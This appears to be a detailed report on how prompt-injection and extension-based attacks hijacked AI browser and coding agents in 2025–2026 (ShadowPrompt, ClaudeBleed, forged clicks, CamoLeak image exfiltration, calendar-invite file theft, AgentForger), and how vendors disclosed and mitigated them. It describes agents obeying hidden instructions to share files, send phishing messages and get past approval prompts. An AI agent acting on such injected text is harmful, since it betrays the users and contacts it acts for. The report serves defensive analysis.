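Researchers and vendors both have an interest in whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell agent security or security testing, and Tenable's scanners are more useful when flaws have CVEs. A vendor that closes a report as intended behaviour avoids an awkward advisory and perhaps an expensive redesign. The university researchers, who had no such product to sell, also published criticism of the vendors' designs.

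The ISO definition of a vulnerability includes design oversights, so a vendor cannot rule one out just by showing that the code has no bug. But the definition also requires a breach of a security policy, so the vendor and whoever reported the flaw must still agree on what that policy was before the definition can settle the question.

### Did the user ask for this?

Someone who installs Atlas wants an agent that can open sites and send messages. But the user in Zenity's test wanted a newsletter, and neither she nor OpenAI intended the agent to send phishing messages to her friends. The attack got past Atlas's check on the use of sensitive sites and its instruction to ask for confirmation before sending a message. The agent therefore broke OpenAI's explicit policy, which makes this a vulnerability under the ISO definition.

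The vendors' premise is more convincing when it is applied to individual abilities. A developer may want her agent to open a database console on her own computer, and that ability is not a flaw merely because an attacker could misuse it.

A vendor can still change an ability that works as designed. Perplexity removed Comet's access to local files, though this took several attempts. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, proposes a wider redesign in which the software keeps a list of every site whose content has entered the conversation. The agent can send requests only to the first site on the list, and can send none once a second site is added, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

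This rule would stop an attacker's page from using the agent to send out data the agent had read on another site. It would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then ordering from the cheaper one. A vendor could reasonably reject the rule to keep that function, but there would still be a flaw to fix.

### Is documentation a sufficient warning?

Anthropic published the success rate of attacks on its extension and, as Willison noted, did not recommend autonomous mode. Anyone who read this first could decide not to install the extension. Documentation is a sensible place to warn about a general risk with no known full fix, because an advisory could not name a safe version to install.

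Documentation is a poor way to tell people something new and specific. Anthropic revised its security page after Guan's report, but project owners who had set up the agent months earlier had no reason to read it again. A standing warning about prompt injection would not have told them that outsiders might already have taken their projects' keys and that they needed new ones.

Some of the people at risk are not customers. The WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's scenario would have received a phishing message from a friend's real account. They had never installed Atlas or seen its documentation, so they could not have accepted the risk.

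### Who controls the setting?

A setting excuses the vendor only if it could have prevented the attack and the user could understand the choice. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic closed another report on the Claude extension on the grounds that the behaviour arises only in tasks the user has already told the agent to run unattended. If that is right, the user had made a relevant choice. Zenity's attack also worked in the mode in which Claude asks before acting, so the user in that case had not made such a choice.

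Microsoft's reply to Tenable best illustrates the vendors' premise, because opening an unknown project is a familiar danger and the setting exists to make the developer think about it. But a developer can trust a project's owners without realising that a file name, perhaps one contributed by a stranger, might act as an instruction to her assistant. Tenable also warns that people approve an agent's steps quickly without fully understanding them. In the attack on GitHub's agent, Guan put the instructions in a comment that the web page did not display, so the developer who assigned the task had no chance to notice them.

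Defaults matter most to people who never open the settings, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner provide good evidence that vendors could choose different ones. When asked to summarise a page, Claude, Gemini, Comet and Atlas's agent mode also read content embedded in it from other sites, while the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. Firefox gave the model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button. An agent can therefore summarise a page without this access, but it will miss whatever the page embeds from other sites.

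According to the University of Washington, browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. This supports the researchers' view that vendors are responsible for defaults. It does not show that every permissive default should receive a CVE, and a vendor could address the criticism by changing the default.

### What does a missing CVE cost?

The researchers' complaint about CVEs is strongest for the GitHub agents. Projects choose which version of such an agent to run and may keep it for a long time, so the usual excuse for staying silent about flaws in hosted services does not apply to a project pinned to an old version. Customers had to take action, which is a reason to assign a CVE number under the CVE Program's rules.

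A CVE would have been less useful for the attack on Claude in Chrome. There was no fixed version to install, so scanners would have flagged every copy of the extension indefinitely, and security teams could easily have started ignoring a warning they could never clear. A plain public notice would have served customers better. Instead, more than six months passed between Anthropic's decision on the first report and Zenity's publication of the full attack.

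Zenity may be partly to blame for that delay, since it presented the work at a conference. But Anthropic's request that researchers stay silent until it gives written notice is hard to justify once the company has decided that no fix is needed. Trail of Bits published its attacks but didn't name the products, because their vendors "declined coordinated disclosure". Users of those products learned that agentic browsers in general had a problem, but couldn't tell whether theirs was one of those tested.

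A vendor can also ask for more proof than a researcher has. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, whereas Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the same findings. Asking for a complete attack helps a vendor sort real dangers from theoretical ones. It works less well for a design flaw, where the researcher argues that any future injection would cross from one site to another. A complete attack also doesn't guarantee a fix, as Zenity's experience with Anthropic shows.

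### Which reports suit which position?

The vendors' position is most convincing for reports that add nothing a customer could act on. If a researcher finds one more wording that sometimes fools a model, the documentation already covers the risk and a separate CVE would help nobody. The position is also fairly convincing when the attack depends on a clear user choice, such as letting the agent run unattended.

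The researchers' position is stronger when an attack crosses a limit that the vendor itself set or succeeds against someone who chose the cautious mode, as Zenity's attacks on Atlas and Claude did. It is also stronger when an attack leaves customers with something to clean up, as Guan's did.

The MCP dispute is harder to classify because the people who are told the behaviour is expected are not the people at risk. A developer building a server can use that information to add her own protection, but the person who later connects the server to her agent usually cannot tell whether the developer did so.

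A company can warn its customers without first agreeing that its own product has a vulnerability. Particle reports that the password manager 1Password published an advisory and added protective options in late January 2026, after Zenity showed that a hijacked Comet, Perplexity's agent, could take over a user's 1Password account. 1Password did not make the agent, but its customers were at risk and had a setting they could change.

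## What happened with the Claude browser extension in 2026?

Anthropic opened the beta of its browser extension to every paid plan on 18 December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt* says the firm reported a flaw eight days later that let any website give the agent commands. In April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported a related flaw that it named ClaudeBleed. Manifold Security reported two more weaknesses in May.

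All four flaws involved missing checks in the extension's code, a kind of bug that can usually be fixed completely. Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in the extension within three weeks, but it only partly fixed ClaudeBleed and by mid-July had not patched the flaws Manifold found.

| Date | Event | Extension version |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Koi Security reports ShadowPrompt | Before 1.0.41 |
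| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic fixes the extension | 1.0.41 |
| March 2026 | ShadowPrompt becomes public | |
| 27 April 2026 | LayerX reports ClaudeBleed | 1.0.69 |
| 28 April 2026 | Anthropic calls the report a duplicate and promises a fix | |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic releases a partial fix | 1.0.70 |
| 21 May 2026 | Manifold reports two weaknesses | 1.0.72 |
| 7 July 2026 | Manifold finds the affected code unchanged | 1.0.80 |
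| 14 July 2026 | Still no patch, 54 days after Manifold's report | 1.0.80 |
| 28 July 2026 | Anthropic updates the extension again | 1.0.84 |
| 26 August 2026 | Anthropic announces general availability | |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's safety page still calls the Chrome version a beta | |

### ShadowPrompt

Chrome extensions can receive messages from web pages. Claude in Chrome used these messages in its introductory tour, where a page on claude.ai could start a demonstration task. The extension passed any text it received this way to the model as the user's request.

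The extension checked where each message came from, but it accepted every address ending in claude.ai. Arkose Labs, a supplier, used one of those addresses to host puzzles that distinguish people from bots. Koi Security found an outdated puzzle page there that would run code from any other website. A hostile site could load that page invisibly and use it to send commands to the agent. In Koi Security's demonstration, visiting such a site was enough to give the attacker lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

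Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. The new version, released 20 days after the report, accepted messages only from claude.ai itself. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were still at risk until Arkose Labs repaired its page, which it did on 19 February. Koi Security retested everything on 24 February and found nothing left to fix. By the time The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaw in March, users could protect themselves by making sure they had version 1.0.41 or later.

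Koi Security praised Anthropic's security team for its speed, and the case followed normal coordinated disclosure. The new check removed the cause of ShadowPrompt by stopping other websites from sending commands. But the tour's message channel still accepted any text from claude.ai.

### ClaudeBleed

LayerX used the same channel three months later. Its researchers could send messages from claude.ai itself, so they did not need a faulty puzzle page.

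When a web page sends a message to an extension, the browser identifies the site the message came from, but not whose code sent it. Ad blockers, grammar checkers and many other extensions add scripts to the pages a user visits, and these scripts can run as part of the page. If one of them sends a message from a page on claude.ai, the browser reports the sender as claude.ai, just as it would for Anthropic's own code. After ShadowPrompt, Anthropic had made sure that messages came from claude.ai, but it still had no way to tell whether its own code had sent them.

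LayerX built a small extension that requested no special permissions and only declared that it would run a script on claude.ai. The researchers used it to make the agent share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy code from a private repository. They also had the agent summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message. The agent asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the extension could give that confirmation itself. The agent consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, until the researchers changed the labels on the page so that it misjudged what a button did.

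Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same issue and had written a fix that would remove the affected part of the extension. Version 1.0.70 did not remove that part, according to LayerX. Instead, Anthropic added an approval step in the extension's side panel, which other extensions cannot click on.

LayerX found two ways around this step. In the autonomous mode, "Act without asking" (which Anthropic now calls "Skip all approvals"), the agent never asked for approval and the original attack still worked. A hostile extension could also open a second panel that acted without asking, even if the user had chosen to approve actions. The update was therefore an interim mitigation. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

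LayerX recommended that Anthropic make each sender prove its identity, accept messages only from named extensions, and tie every approval to one specific action. The first is difficult because if Anthropic gave its web page a password to send with each message, another script in the same page might be able to read it. Tying approvals to single actions would help even when the extension cannot identify the sender, as long as the user gives the approval somewhere that other scripts cannot reach.

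### The nine fixed tasks

Anthropic made a larger change in May. The Hacker News reports that it stopped outside code from sending the agent free text and limited such code to nine tasks whose wording is built into the extension. LayerX could still send free text to version 1.0.70, so the limit probably arrived in one of the next two releases.

Three of the tasks are practice exercises for new users. Three use the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites, and the other three use the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and most recent Google Doc, including its comments. With the limit in place, an attacker could no longer choose the agent's instructions. None of the tasks, as described, shares a file with an outsider or copies source code, so the limit blocked the most damaging of LayerX's attacks.

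However, outside code could still start any of the nine tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic had changed which tasks could be requested without changing who could request them. A user normally starts a task by clicking a button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this record. Manifold showed that another extension could forge the click and start a task.

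The consequences depended on the approval mode. In the default mode, then called "Ask before acting", the forged click opened the side panel with the task loaded, but the user still had to approve the task before the agent read anything. Manifold gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 (high) in this mode. With "Act without asking" on, the task ran without approval, and Manifold raised the score to 9.6 (critical).

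The finder assigned these scores, and the higher one may overstate the danger of some tasks. Neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* explains how an attacker would collect the mail after the agent had read it. LayerX had found that a web page cannot see into the side panel where the agent works. Tasks that change something can do harm even if the attacker collects nothing. According to TechRadar, one such task clicks the unsubscribe links in promotional emails, and another can alter sales leads in Salesforce.

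Manifold also found that an instruction passed to the side panel as it opens can make it start with approvals switched off, without showing a consent screen. A red banner warns the user, but only after the agent can already act. TechRadar reports that only Anthropic's scheduled-task feature is supposed to use this instruction, and Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to send it. Manifold warned that a future bug could make this possible, and that an attacker could then combine the instruction with a forged click to run a task without approval, even for a cautious user.

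LayerX had described something similar in early May, when it opened its second panel. If both companies are right, Anthropic had blocked outside access to the instruction by the time Manifold looked, but left the instruction in the code.

Manifold proposed small repairs for both flaws. For one, an added line of code would reject clicks made by scripts. This would have stopped the forged click completely, though other routes from the page to the agent might have remained. For the other, the panel could ignore the instruction and always start by asking.

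### How Anthropic closed Manifold's reports

Anthropic acknowledged both reports on 22 May and later closed them. It said the forged click was part of the wider problem it was already tracking under ClaudeBleed, a report that "remains open pending a complete fix." It closed the side panel report as informative because the extension sends the instruction only for unattended tasks.

Malwarebytes says Anthropic closed both reports "as resolved", but The Hacker News and TechRadar agree on the two separate reasons. The confusion probably arose because, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report that was supposed to cover the forged click as resolved before 9 June.

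Yet when Anthropic released version 1.0.80 on 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code identical to that in version 1.0.72, despite eight releases in between. The Hacker News independently unpacked version 1.0.80, went through all 90 of its code files and found both weaknesses still there.

Anthropic did not say whether "resolved" meant that a fix was on its way or that the company had decided to accept the remaining risk. By 14 July it had published no response to Manifold and no advisory, and The Hacker News found no CVE for either weakness.

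Closing the forged-click report as a duplicate was reasonable because Manifold had found another symptom of a problem Anthropic already knew about. But closing duplicates only works if the original report stays open until someone fixes the cause. Once Anthropic marked the internal report as resolved, Manifold had no open report where it could track the fix.

Users were exposed for longer than the 54 days between Manifold's report and 14 July. The faulty code existed before the report, and 14 July is only the last date on which The Hacker News confirmed that there was no patch. By then, 78 days had passed since LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, the wider problem, and LayerX's report duplicated an earlier one. Both periods were within the 90 days that Anthropic gives other vendors, but longer than the 30 days it plans to give them for serious flaws.

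None of these accounts reports an attack on a real user. An attacker would first need an extension on the victim's computer that could run scripts on claude.ai.

### What users could do

For ShadowPrompt, users only had to update the extension. In July the newest version still had the flaws, so The Hacker News and Malwarebytes recommended other precautions:

- Turn off "Act without asking".
- Review other browser extensions, especially any that can read or change data on claude.ai, and remove those you do not fully trust.
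- Limit the agent's access to sensitive accounts such as Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar.
- Consider disabling Claude in Chrome on computers used for sensitive mail, documents or business accounts until Anthropic releases a more complete fix.

Turning off "Act without asking" was the quickest of these. It brought back the approval box, although another extension could still forge the click that made the box appear. Turning the setting off would have been less reliable in early May, when LayerX could open a panel where the user's choice had no effect.

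Removing other extensions dealt with the forged click more directly, because the attack needs another extension to start it. But it is hard to know which ones to remove. Many ordinary extensions have access to every website, including claude.ai, and a trustworthy extension can become dangerous if an attacker takes over its updates. Chrome lets users restrict which sites an extension can run on, so someone who needs a grammar checker can keep it off claude.ai.

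Anthropic's general advice is to use the extension in a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. This would have been particularly useful here because each Chrome profile has its own sign-ins and extensions. A new profile used only for Claude would not include the user's main inbox or a hostile extension, unless the user synced them from the old profile.

Disabling the extension was the most disruptive option, but it did not require users to judge correctly which of their other extensions were safe. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans could disable it for everyone with a switch Anthropic had added in December 2025.

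### What has changed since July?

Anthropic kept updating the extension. On 28 July, the Chrome Web Store's *Claude* listing showed version 1.0.84 and 12 million users, compared with Koi Security's earlier figure of more than 3 million. The listing describes new features but does not mention the forged click or the side panel, so the higher version number is not evidence that Anthropic had fixed either.

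On 26 August, according to its blog, Anthropic announced that the extension was ready for general use. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes this decision to better defences against prompt injection. Anthropic's current test uses attacks from professional testers. Without additional safeguards, 3.8% of attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The announcement does not mention ClaudeBleed or Manifold's findings.

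Good results on this test are weak evidence of protection against a forged click, which does not depend on hostile text. The automated check on the agent's actions might not help either. It flags actions that do not match the user's request, but a forged click creates a false request that the agent's actions would match. The check might still block a step that looked dangerous in itself, but reading an inbox after an apparent request to do so would probably look normal.

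Changes to the approval modes also affect the July advice. By the start of August, Anthropic had renamed "Ask before acting" to "Manually approve". That mode is no longer the default in the Cowork side panel, which most paid plans now use. The panel starts in "Automatically approve", according to Anthropic's permissions guide in November.

Manifold based its lower score of 7.7 on a default setting that required the user to approve a forged task. If the forged click still works, a user who has never changed the settings in the new panel might not see an approval box. Getting the protection recommended in July requires choosing "Manually approve", because switching from "Skip all approvals" to "Automatically approve" does not bring back a prompt for every action.

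During the same months, Anthropic also relaxed its ban on Claude permanently deleting emails and files. In August, its guide listed this among the things Claude would never do. By November, Claude could do it with the user's explicit permission.

Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about whether the extension is still in beta. The August announcement describes it as generally available on every paid plan, and the permissions guide no longer has the beta label. In November, the safety page still described it as "in beta in the Chrome browser", perhaps because nobody had updated that sentence.

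Dispatch, a related product, had a similar weakness for longer. It lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on a computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how a browser extension with control of claude.ai could use Dispatch to send the agent commands as if they came from the user. The approval buttons appeared on the web page, where the extension could press them, so requiring the user's approval gave no protection. Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported the flaw on 14 May. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally.

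In October Anthropic told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November the researchers said the flaw could still be exploited. According to Dispatch's help page, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing users "can keep using it for now."

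## What can a vendor switch off before it has a full fix?

Users of the Claude extension had to change their own settings to protect themselves while Anthropic released partial fixes. A vendor can also switch off a feature or the whole service for its users, or just add a warning. Broader measures usually stop more attacks but take more of the product away from users.

| Measure | What it stops | What users lose | How it reaches them | How to check it |
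|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the service offline | All new attacks through the service | The whole service | Server switch, at once | Try to connect |
| Withdraw one feature | Attacks that need the feature | That feature | At once if hosted, otherwise by software update | Repeat the reported attack, with variations |
| Block one route by which data can leave | Theft by that route | Often little | At once if hosted, otherwise by software update | Watch what leaves the browser during a test attack |
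| Change a default | Attacks on people who keep the default | Some convenience | Server switch or update, but existing users may keep their old setting | Look at both a new account and an old one |
| Add a warning | Nothing, unless users act on it | A little time | At once in the product, more slowly by email | Count how many users change the setting |

If a vendor builds a remote switch into its browser or extension before anyone reports a flaw, it can turn off a feature without waiting for each copy of the software to update.

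### Taking the service offline

Asana, which makes project-management software, released its beta connector for AI assistants on 1 May 2025. A bug, apparently present from the start, could let one customer's assistant retrieve another customer's projects and tasks. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the connector offline to investigate. There was no sign that an attacker had used the bug or that any customer had seen another's data.

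Asana's shutdown of the connector prevented further exposure, and most customers would not have noticed it because the connector was optional. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of more than 130,000 paying customers. Customers who relied on the connector went without it for almost two weeks.

Asana was slower to explain what had happened. IsDown's *MCP Maintenance* (2025), a copy of the company's status log, shows that from 5 June Asana described the outage as "maintenance". It first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified affected customers. Until then, an administrator who checked the log had no reason to suspect a leak.

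This delay mattered because taking the connector offline could not recover data that an assistant had already fetched, which might be in another company's chat history. Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. It also offered records to help them check whether their own data had been exposed. Customers could have started both tasks 12 days earlier. The connector was already offline, so Asana had little need to keep the flaw quiet to avoid alerting attackers, as vendors often do.

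Asana restored the service on 17 June, about 20 hours after the status log first mentioned the bug. SANS, a security training organisation, reports in its *NewsBites* newsletter that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. Asana said it wanted customers to know about the problem first and then decide when to reconnect.

A year later, Meta shut down an agent that attackers were already exploiting. Instagram's AI support assistant sent password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts. The system did not properly check the email address, so the assistant would send a link to an address that had never belonged to the account. This made the assistant a "confused deputy", a program with the authority to start a reset that could not reliably verify who was entitled to one. Anyone who asked for a link could take over an account that lacked two-factor authentication,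 which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the attacks began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that word of the technique spread on Telegram on 31 May and that hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account that weekend. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company discovered the attacks and disabled the assistant on 31 May. By then the attacks had gone on for more than six weeks.

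Switching off the assistant did not affect reset links attackers had already received or accounts they had already entered. So Meta cancelled all links generated through the faulty route and made every potentially affected account pass a security check before anyone could use it again. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) notes that some people were still reporting hijackings while Instagram was alerting users in early June. Attackers may still have been using accounts they had taken earlier, or the shutdown may have taken longer to work than Meta's letter suggests.

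Meta says in its letter that the assistant "functioned as intended" and attributes the missing check to separate code. A full fix is therefore possible, since ordinary code can compare the address in the request with the one on file.

### Withdrawing one feature

Vendors can often switch off the dangerous part of an agent and leave the rest running. Muse, Meta's personal agent, runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) in the company's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Six weeks after the September launch, Meta suspended the feature for sharing Muse chats. Researchers had been able to access 6,800 shared conversations, some of which included internal company documents (Washenko, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, 2026). The suspension could prevent further exposure but could not delete any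 copies people had already made.

No comparable suspension has been widely reported for Dots, the personal agent that OpenAI also launched in September 2026. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened, because a vendor can switch off a hosted feature without explaining why. Asana's "maintenance" notice, for example, did not look like a security measure.

Perplexity withdrew an ability from its browser agent, and had to try twice. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make the agent in Comet search the user's computer, read a file and send the contents to an attacker. The user only had to ask the agent to accept the meeting. Perplexity's response took almost four months:

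- On 22 October 2025, Zenity Labs reported the flaw.
- On 21 November, Bugcrowd, the platform handling the report, raised it to the highest priority.
- On 4 December, Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and said it was working on a fix.
- On 23 January 2026, Perplexity released a block on the addresses that browsers use for local files.
- On 27 January, Zenity Labs reported that the agent could still reach the files if the address was written in a different form. Perplexity started on a second fix the same day.
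- On 11 February, Perplexity released the second fix, and two days later Zenity Labs confirmed that it worked.

Zenity Labs extended its deadline from 90 to 120 days to allow for the second fix. Its parent company, Zenity (2026), announced the research on 3 March, 132 days after the report.

The final block is strong because it does not depend on the model's judgement. The browser's code prevents the agent from opening local files, however persuasive the invitation is, but users can still open them. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity Labs considers a weaker protection.

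Perplexity released the first block 93 days after the report. It could probably have released a rough interim version much earlier, since the block didn't require solving prompt injection, and then looked for other forms of the address while users already had some protection. An earlier block would have made little difference to people who wanted Comet mainly for websites, but anyone who used the agent to work with local files would have lost that function.

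After Perplexity's fix, a calendar invitation could no longer make the agent open local files, but it might still mislead the agent. Zenity was therefore too generous when it wrote in its announcement that Perplexity "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue". In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks including one that took over the user's computer through Comet.

### Blocking a route by which data can leave

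To steal data through an agent, an attacker has to get the agent to read something private and then get the information out. A vendor that cannot reliably prevent the first step may still be able to block the second.

GitHub did this with Copilot Chat in August 2025. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher at the company attached instructions to a proposed code change, in a comment that GitHub does not display. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the change, it followed those instructions. It had that user's permissions, so it could read her private code.

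The attack used images to send out the stolen text. Copilot Chat could include images in its answers, and the user's browser requested each one when it displayed the answer. GitHub sends such requests through its own relay, partly to prevent data theft. The researcher got around this protection, so that the sequence of requests spelled out the private text to a server he controlled. The images were too small and transparent for the user to see. In one test, he obtained the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project. He gave the Copilot Chat flaw a CVSS score of 9.6, which is critical.

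GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. It reported that the flaw was fixed as of 14 August, about eight weeks before Legit Security published its account. Copilot Chat is built into GitHub's website, so users there did not have to install anything. They could no longer see images in its answers, a minor inconvenience in a tool used mainly to discuss code. Customers could check the change by asking Copilot Chat to display an image.

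GitHub's change fully fixed the leak through images, because an assistant that displays no images cannot leak anything through them. It was only an interim mitigation for prompt injection, because it did not stop Copilot Chat from following a stranger's instructions. The researcher had also made the assistant recommend a malicious software package and write a link that would send him private data if the user clicked it, and neither attack needs images. Two months later, Tenable could still make Copilot Chat follow instructions hidden in a file name, although it tested the version in a code editor.

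### Changing a default

A vendor can keep a risky feature but leave it off until a user turns it on. Unlike an optional safeguard, this protects people who never open their settings. Zenity's second report about Comet shows this difference and how one company can reduce the harm from another's flaw.

On 3 November 2025, Zenity told Perplexity and the password manager 1Password that a hijacked Comet agent could copy passwords from an unlocked vault. In a more serious version, the agent changed the user's 1Password password and sent the attacker the other details needed to sign in. The attacker could then open the whole vault unless the user had set up two-factor authentication.

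Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that its own product had no vulnerability, since the agent was using the access of a user who had already signed in. Even so, on 30 January 2026 it published *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) and added an option to stop the extension from automatically signing users in to the 1Password website. The advisory recommends locking the extension when visiting untrusted pages and considering a confirmation prompt before the extension fills in a login. The agent cannot see this prompt, so it cannot approve its own request.

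Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* concludes that these two settings together would have prevented the attack. But 1Password left automatic sign-in on by default and made the login prompt optional, so customers who missed the advisory were as exposed as before.

Perplexity's strongest measure, introduced on 13 February, was a list of websites on which the agent may not operate. With 1Password on that list, the agent could not have entered the vault however it was misled, but again users had to add the site themselves.

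1Password had a better reason than Perplexity to leave its default unchanged. Turning off automatic sign-in would have inconvenienced all 1Password customers, including those who never use an AI browser, while changing Perplexity's default would have affected only Comet users. Perplexity could have blocked Comet's agent from the main password managers by default and let users remove the block. This would have inconvenienced few users, since few people need an agent to browse their vault.

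According to the advisory, the extension can fill in or open only one item at a time. This limits how fast an agent can copy passwords, but does not help once an attacker has taken over the account. An outside company can also protect only its own service. 1Password's settings were available two weeks before Perplexity's, but they did not protect the user's email or calendar.

### Adding a warning

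Muse had security problems within weeks of its launch. On 22 September 2026, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that had become public before Meta commented or released a patch. A few days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) carried a Reuters report about a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty. Reuters said nobody had previously disclosed this flaw, so it was probably different from the first. Meta responded by making its warnings to users clearer, as The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) also reported.

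A warning is quick to add and leaves every feature working, but it only protects people who read it and know what to do. 1Password's advisory is a good model because readers can quickly tell whether they need to do anything, which they couldn't from a general reminder that agents can make mistakes. It says that customers may be affected if they use an AI browser that can act for them, let it read content from outsiders, and keep the password extension unlocked at the same time. It then names the setting to change and explains where to find it.

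When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, disabling the affected feature protects users better than even a good warning. Instagram users could have protected themselves by turning on two-factor authentication, but many would not have seen a notice in time. Disabling the assistant stopped it from sending reset links for any account, whether or not the owner had acted.

### When should a vendor switch a feature back on?

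A vendor should remove the cause of a flaw before restoring the feature. Asana corrected its code before it brought the connector back, and Meta promised to repair the email check before relaunching its support assistant. With prompt injection, the vendor usually cannot remove the cause, and the hostile text may remain in a user's calendar or in a comment on her code. The same attack could work again if the vendor switched the feature back on unchanged.

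The vendor can then leave the feature off permanently or bring back a narrower version. Perplexity might let the agent read a file the user has chosen, and GitHub might load an image only when the user clicks it. CamoLeak needed a long series of images, so requiring a click for each one would make the attack impractical while still letting users see an occasional diagram.

The person who reported the flaw should test the fix, because they know the attack well and have a reason to look for ways around it. Zenity Labs found the gap in Perplexity's first block in four days. If Perplexity had announced success on 23 January without asking for a retest, its users would have trusted a block that did not work. Asana found its own bug, so it had no outside reporter to ask, but a vendor in that position can bring in a tester who did not write the fix.

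A vendor should also cancel any token or reset link that an attacker could hold, because one issued before the repair may still work afterwards. Meta did this with its reset links. Asana went further and disconnected every user of its connector, including those whose data the bug had never exposed. This is reasonable when the vendor cannot be sure which connections are safe, though every customer then has to set up the connection again.

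Finally, before the feature returns, the vendor should tell users what happened, even where the law does not require it. Users need to know what may have leaked, what to check and whether the restored feature works differently. Asana gave its customers less than a day's notice, but they had to reconnect manually, so they could take longer.

Meta's messages to Instagram users show why a notice should also explain the reason it was sent. Instagram began sending affected users password-reset notifications in the first week of June, according to Whittaker, but the Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date Meta notified consumers of the breach. Until then, some users may have had only an unexpected password-reset message without a full explanation. Since the attackers had also been triggering password resets, a cautious user might well have ignored it.

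## What does turning off autonomous mode protect against?

If a vendor has not switched off a risky feature, users can often make the agent ask before it acts. The Hacker News and Malwarebytes recommended this for the Claude extension in July 2026. Changing the setting takes a few seconds and needs no update. The protection depends on how well the approval step works and whether the user pays attention to it.

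### How an approval step works

In an approval step, the agent proposes an action, such as sending a file. The software shows the user a description of the action and carries it out only if the user approves. This gives the user a chance to stop the harm a prompt injection would cause, but it does not prevent the injection itself, because the agent may already have followed instructions in a stranger's email by the time it proposes the action.

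An approval step stops an attack only under four conditions:

- Only a person can answer the prompt. In the first ClaudeBleed attacks, a hostile browser extension gave the confirmation itself.
- The prompt describes what will really happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, counts 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.
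- The agent has to ask before every harmful action. In one of Zenity's attacks, the user approved a plan that included Google Drive, and the agent then shared every file there with the attacker.
- The person reads and understands the prompt. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. If the agent asks before every step, people stop reading the prompts. If it asks once, for a whole plan, they pay more attention but also approve steps they have not seen. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. Some probably reject a plan because they want the job done differently, but they have at least read it. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*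 warns that the agent in the Claude extension may go beyond what users meant to approve, and that users may get used to approving its requests.

### An agent built with approvals off

An approval setting protects a user only from the agents it applies to. OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents that work with their company email, files and chat. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent builder, which Zenity named AgentForger. A malicious link could carry instructions to the builder, which treated them as the employee's own. After one click on the link, the builder could create an agent without asking the employee to confirm anything. The agent would take orders from the attacker, use the apps the employee had already connected and run with its approval prompts turned off.

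SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* adds that the employee had to be signed in to ChatGPT, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected app. Setting her existing agents to ask before acting would not have helped, because the attacker's agent came with its own settings. A company-wide approval rule would have helped only if the agent's builder could not override it.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI acknowledged it within a day and had fully fixed it by 8 June, more than six weeks before Zenity published, by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The fix would not necessarily have removed existing agents, so a cautious administrator would also have looked for agents that nobody remembered building.

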